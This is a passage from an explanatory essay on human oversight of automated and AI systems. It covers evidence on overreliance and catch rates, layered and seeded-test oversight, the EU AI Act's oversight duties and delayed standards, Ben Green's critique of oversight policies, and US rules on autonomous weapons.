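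One possible explanation is that forcing helps when people can easily see who is right. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the photograph. Participants who were unsure about a heart murmur had no such clear evidence. Research on explanations fits this idea. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. But none of this research compared the heart and meal tasks directly.

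A first judgement can be useful even if it does not improve the final decision. By comparing first and final answers, an organisation can learn how well its staff do without the machine and how often the machine's output leads them to abandon a correct answer. It could collect first judgements for only a sample of cases to save time.

### Evidence for other remedies

Workload limits have some support from measured catch rates. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose hit rate on projected threats began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The first drop was 2%, and the decline then sped up. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between positions about every 20 minutes. Neither study compared rotation schedules, and the best schedule for reviewing AI outputs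 may be quite different from the best one for airport screening. An organisation that runs seeded tests could find a suitable schedule by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

The evidence for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions is weaker. Developers reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its individual requests, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

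Independent information helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the trader at Citigroup, but it isn't always enough. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants had the recording itself, and many still followed the wrong advice. People may need information clearer than a faint murmur before they will trust it over a system with a good reputation.

There is more evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation than that practice without it restores them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors detected fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, after they had begun using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period may explain the drop, and the review calls the evidence limited. It proposes regular audits of how well clinicians do without AI,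 which would reveal a decline whatever the cause. It also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough.

Interface changes have made oversight more pleasant, but it is unclear whether they make it more effective. Faas and colleagues used the workshops in which participants checked AI-graded exams to derive twelve considerations for designing such work. Participants wanted to understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers.

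In the three-month study of tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant, Faas and colleagues tried six changes to the interface. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to focus on and made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But they still did not know whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer had wanted to check the feedback's quality first, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues concluded that better interface design can't make up for a missing link between feedback and results.

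The study was small and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. More interesting work may keep people attentive, but a filter could lead them away from the conversations that contain errors.

### Watching the system as a whole

A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that a classifier is getting worse. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist, for example, corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or withdraw the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than individual doctors to detect malfunctions across many cases.

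Regular checks on a sample of results can reveal a drop in accuracy without relying on someone to sense that something is wrong. Suppose a hospital checks 20 of a classifier's results against ultrasound scans each week and raises an alarm if five or more are wrong. If the classifier is still 90% accurate, there will be a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If its accuracy has dropped to 60%, each weekly check has about a 95% chance of detecting the drop. Patients may still receive wrong results before the alarm, and the check could miss a fault that affects only a rare condition.

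Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for organisations to record what signals the overseers at each layer receive, how they interpret them, when they should intervene and what authority they have. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. A completed template can expose such gaps, but it can't show that an overseer would catch an error. Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight as an open problem.

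### Checklists and empirical tests

An inspector could check oversight with a list of requirements or by testing the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for the EU's AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training and a warning about trusting the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but the waterworks in the first section would satisfy the stop-button item even if pressing the button froze the program with the chlorine valve open.

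In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected problems, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs. Such tests need people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not apply to another workplace. The company might also have to repeat the tests whenever the software or the staff changed. Some harms are hard to test for. To plant an unfair decision among the system's outputs, for example, the researchers first have to agree on what counts as unfair, and different definitions of fairness can conflict.

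Small businesses may not be able to afford this. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result.

That condition may be too weak, since a nominal overseer can produce a clear checklist. It would be better to require a test whenever a company's safety case depends on the overseer, with a stricter test for a larger claimed risk reduction. A company that claims no reduction could use the checklist alone. If a company claims a tenfold reduction, its overseers would need to catch 29 out of 29 representative seeded errors, the same run of successes Petrov would have needed, or 45 out of 46 if they missed one.

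## Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, education, migration or biometric identification. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software.

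### Design first, then people

Article 9, in the European Commission's current text of the act, obliges providers to identify a system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to act against them. It puts the measures in much the same order as safety engineers do:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that design can't eliminate.
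3. Give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. An earlier version of the act would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible. The final version is more lenient and gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

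- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The last item would also rule out the waterworks' stop button if it froze the program with the chlorine valve open. But the article covers little of self-control beyond awareness of automation bias, which only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment. It also doesn't address whether the overseer has a motive to intervene, which the clerks in Poland's job centres lacked.

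Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, check that the input data are suitable, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

Under this division of duties, the provider has to judge the remaining risk before the sale, but the deployer chooses the overseer afterwards. Suppose a diagnostic program makes a dangerous error in one scan in 1,000, and the provider considers harm in one scan in 10,000 acceptable. If the provider assumes that doctors catch 95% of the errors, only one scan in 20,000 leads to harm, and the system passes. If the doctors at a busy hospital catch only half, one scan in 2,000 leads to harm, which is five times the limit. The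 system is then too dangerous by the provider's own standard, even if the hospital has appointed competent doctors with full authority.

### Two people for biometric identification

The act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the second check disproportionate.

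Separate checks are better than two people looking at one screen together, but the same pictures may still mislead both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both confirm only 4%. But if 15% of the false matches are lookalikes who fool every reviewer, each reviewer confirms about 6% of the rest, and both confirm about 15% of all false matches. The second reviewer then reduces the errors by about a quarter instead of four-fifths.

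The possible waiver of the second check covers some of the uses where a wrong match can do the most harm. In the London trials that Green cites, which were not subject to EU rules, police officers greatly overestimated how many of the system's matches were correct. A second officer who also overestimated the system's accuracy might not have helped much, but dropping the second check does nothing to correct the first officer's mistakes.

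### Does the act forbid using a person instead of safe design?

The act forbids the most obvious form of using human oversight in place of safety design. A provider who leaves out a feasible safeguard because somebody will be watching the system breaks the first rule in Article 9's list.

An example from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, shows how easily people overlook that rule. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) explains why oversight is necessary with a hypothetical insulin pump whose sensor fails. The AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor having checked. But a doctor who sees only the faulty reading may well find the dose reasonable. A second sensor or a hard limit on the dose would deal with the failure more directly, and Article 9 requires the provider to look for such measures first. Elsewhere, the guide sensibly advises that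 the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be.

The act's wording still leaves room for weaker designs. The words "in particular" in Article 14 mean that oversight may also address risks that other measures could have reduced. Article 9 requires providers to strike an "appropriate balance" when they combine the act's requirements. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, allows backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them. By contrast, the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires the car to stop safely if the driver never responds.

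The act also does not limit how much risk reduction a provider may attribute to the overseer. A provider could add every feasible safeguard, find that the remaining risk is still too high, and then judge it acceptable by assuming an excellent overseer. This form of nominal oversight is less obvious and would be harder for regulators to prove.

Regulators could use the act's testing rules against nominal oversight. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which include effective oversight. Providers must run these tests before selling the system, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Together, these rules support requiring providers to set a minimum catch rate and test whether representative overseers reach it. A provider could reply that Article 14 requires only a system that people *can* oversee effectively,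 and that it doesn't control whom the deployer appoints. That reply has some force, but a provider that relies on a 95% catch rate to call the risk acceptable should have to show where the figure comes from.

A 2026 change may create another way around the rules by narrowing the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, but not if it is intended solely for automation or efficiency. The vendor of the waterworks' program could therefore describe it as automation and the employee as the safeguard, much as a lender can avoid the GDPR's Article 22 by adding a reviewer. A regulator might reject that description, since a wrong dose could poison a town, but the vendor would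 have a reason to try it.

### Later dates and missing standards

Providers and deployers don't have to meet these duties yet. The same regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules for listed uses would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

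The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She also thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. The extra time could benefit human oversight, because providers can use it to run seeded tests like those airports use, but they have less reason to run them until they know what evidence regulators will accept.

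Standards can settle that question. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. By October 2026, they had published only the one on quality management.

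The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. Human oversight was originally to share a standard with logging and transparency, but now has a part of its own. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes many of the problems that earlier accidents and experiments revealed:

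| Heading in the draft | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | The Therac-25 delivered an overdose in less than a second |
| Overload and conflict | Developers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
| Limitations on residual risk | Spanish railway engineers "exported" the risk of a curve to the driver |
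| Testing for automation bias | Students followed wrong instructions although the correct reading was on the screen |
| Safe state transition | The waterworks' stop button might leave the valve open |

The heading on residual risk is in the group on measures the deployer carries out, where a provider would be most tempted to leave risks to somebody else. For biometric identification, other headings cover the independence of reviewers and technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed matches. Such measures would be the kind of interlock that Replit's approval instruction lacked.

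These headings would make a good agenda for a hazard analysis, but the standard's value will depend on what providers have to do under each one. A clause on reaction time, for example, could require a provider to measure how long overseers need and compare it with how long the hazard allows, or it could require only an estimate in the manual. A test for automation bias is of little use unless the provider has to change the system after a poor result.

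The public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. Two weeks later, the European Parliament still listed every standard as under development except the one on quality management. Conforming to the oversight draft therefore doesn't yet give a provider the legal presumption, and the draft may still change.

A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. It became a draft international standard in November 2025, and comments closed on 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Following it could help a company organise its oversight, but would not create a presumption that the company complies with the AI Act unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

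### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

The AI Act is one of many policies that call for human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Most policymakers cite no evidence that people can, and those who discuss the evidence usually express doubts, especially because people may rely too much on algorithms.

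His second criticism is that if the overseer can't correct the algorithm, an oversight requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable and allows a government to use it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the front-line overseer for the algorithm's mistakes. On this view, an ineffective oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because without it the agency might have had to defend the algorithm.

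Whether requiring human oversight causes harm depends on what would happen without the requirement. If a legislature would reject an unreliable welfare algorithm unless a clerk checked its results, a clerk who checks in name only makes the harm possible. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a weak check may prevent a few wrong decisions. Green's argument applies most strongly to laws that allow a system to be used only if a human is involved.

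He proposes to replace this condition with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing, showing that the algorithm respects fundamental rights, suits the decision and is trustworthy. It would also need evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

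Under such a rule, Poland's labour ministry would have had to test whether clerks could recognise a wrong profile before the program started sorting unemployed people. A trial with the usual caseload would probably have shown that clerks had little time to consider profiles and were afraid to change them. The ministry could then have given them more time, changed the program or dropped it.

The requirement would take time to meet, and the delay can also do harm. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and an algorithm would reduce the share of wrong ones from 20% to 15%. A year's delay would result in 500 extra wrong decisions. But if the algorithm would raise the share to 22%, using it untested would cause 200 extra wrong decisions every year until somebody notices.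 An agency can shorten the delay by testing officials on old cases whose correct outcomes it knows.

In a public review, citizens who have to approve a long technical report by a deadline may be no better able to evaluate it than a clerk who has to approve a profile. The review would need people with the expertise and time to examine the agency's evidence, and the power to reject the algorithm.

### Why keep the duty to provide oversight?

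Green does not want governments to leave decisions entirely to algorithms. Officials have to treat similar cases alike, which favours fixed rules, but they must also respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. An algorithm applies the rules it has been given, so somebody must be able to make an exception for a person whose situation nobody anticipated.

The duty in Article 14 is also useful because it forces companies to build override and stop functions, so that an overseer who notices a failure can act. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could depart from a wrong risk score because the score was only one part of their decision. If software had opened investigations by itself, they could not have used their knowledge of the families to overrule a wrong score.

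Both reasons support giving people information and control, but they don't justify assuming that people will catch most errors. A legislature can therefore keep the oversight duty without accepting a human's presence as evidence of safety. Such a law would require an override function for every high-risk system, but let a provider rely on the overseer only as far as tests support it.

Rules for American federal agencies come closer to this than many of the policies in Green's survey. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which treated an AI system as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that largely determined a decision was therefore covered even if an official signed off on it. Agencies had to test such a system before using it, assess its benefits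 and risks, train its operators and monitor it in use. They also had to provide suitable human oversight, a way for people to appeal and, where practicable, a fail-safe to limit serious harm.

This resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, since the agency had to examine the system itself and couldn't simply rely on an official to oversee it. But the memorandum did not require separate evidence that the oversight worked, or public approval before use. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. Unlike the EU's act, the memorandum applied only to federal agencies, not to private employers or banks.

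### Human judgment over weapons

Military rules use vaguer terms than these civilian ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, the official in charge said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

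The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or when somebody must exercise it. With the Patriot system, an operator may judge each launch, or a commander may judge only whether to switch the battery to automatic mode. Either could count as human judgment, although the second leaves an operator with seconds to veto a mistake. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people often use the directive's phrase about human judgment interchangeably with "meaningful human control". The two can differ considerably, since a commander may exercise careful judgment before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, but then has no control over it if a school bus enters the target area.

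Diplomats have had the same difficulty at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2019, the participating countries agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. This means that a human should answer for an attack, but it doesn't ensure that they can prevent it. The talks work by consensus, so countries that want a stricter rule need the agreement of those developing the weapons.

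Because the directive focuses on weapon systems, it may also leave out software that selects targets for people to approve. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would direct attention to the stage where Lavender allegedly failed. An officer who gets 20 seconds to approve a target is a weak safeguard even if the pilot who later drops the bomb has full control of the aircraft.

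In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly. But shorter testing would also make human judgment worse, because operators learn from tests when to distrust a weapon.

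The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach that month in its draft of the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft broadly supported autonomous weapons but specified what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. They would need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

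These requirements would have addressed some of the Patriot's problems in 2003. The crew that shot down the British Tornado lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, so better monitoring data might have saved the aircraft. A manual control would not have helped, because the crew could already decline to fire but did not know they should.

The draft's testing rules might have done more. They would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. A realistic test for Iraq would have included thousands of friendly flights and very few missiles, and could have revealed the false reports before the war. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

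The committee also wanted a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a database could preserve lessons from successful rescues. These lessons are easily lost, as they were after the flight before the Lion Air crash.

Finally, the draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, although another Senate bill proposed that ban. In December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, based on its own version and the one the House of Representatives had passed. Even under a strict ban on automated launch decisions, the officer who decides would need a source of information that does not depend on the AI, as Petrov had in the ground radar.
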